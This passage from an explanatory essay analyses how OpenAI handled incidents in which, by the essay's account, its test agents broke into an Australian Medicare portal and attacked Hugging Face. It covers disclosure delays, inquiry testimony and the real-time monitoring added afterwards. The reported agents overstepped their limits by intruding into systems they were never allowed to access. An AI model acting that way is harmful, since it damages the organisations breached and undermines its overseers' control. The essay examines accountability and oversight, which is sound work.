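On 18 June OpenAI could presumably have stopped its own test, which would have ended the intrusion however the agent had got in. But nobody at the company knew about the intrusion. The company could also have avoided the problem by keeping its agents off the internet, just as the prescription operator can avoid harm by stopping her system every morning. But that would have made the test pointless, because the agent's task was to look things up online.

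In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which prompted OpenAI to review its earlier tests. The company had the records and knew how to search them, but the review covered billions of runs, so finding out what had happened took weeks. By early October it was spending more than 500,000 dollars a day on such work and using its own AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

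OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell anyone in Australia for another 29 days. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave an Australian parliamentary inquiry much the same reason on 6 October and said the response "was not good enough".

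Whether OpenAI lacked knowledge it needed in August depends on the goal. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it meant to give agencies a detailed report once it had finished investigating. It needed more facts for that. To let Services Australia protect the portal, it needed only to write that an agent seemed to have got in and describe what it knew so far. That message would have been useful whether the breach was serious or trivial, and if there had been no breach, it would have wasted a few hours of somebody's time. OpenAI therefore had a plan that worked in every case it could not rule out, but did not use it.

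Services Australia, by contrast, could take the portal offline but did not know it had a reason to. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Australia's own investigation will also examine why government systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). From 12 August at the latest, the company and the agency together knew how to close the hole, as the robber and the absent banker together know how to open the safe.

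When OpenAI did write to the agency, on 10 September, its staff knew it was time to act but chose a slow way of doing it. They used an address where the public can report security problems. The agency checked that inbox once a day and read the message nearly 36 hours after it arrived. Kwon says in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that staff regarded the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts.

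Some of the remaining delay was on the Australian side. The agency's specialists spent until 15 September confirming the weakness, and took the portal offline that evening. They could have done so as soon as they read the email, since a few days without statistics would have harmed few people. But if the agency did this for every message in a public inbox, anyone with an email account could shut down the portal. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email.

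Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during testing, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it should not. The company will also notify those affected before it fully understands what has happened. Kwon said these changes let the company warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, compared with 84 days for the Medicare portal.

That is one case, and the evidence for it is the company's own statement. Like the written rule for the prescription system, the alarm covers only what its makers thought of. The company is still reviewing its older tests, as far back as November 2025 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. It has already told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.
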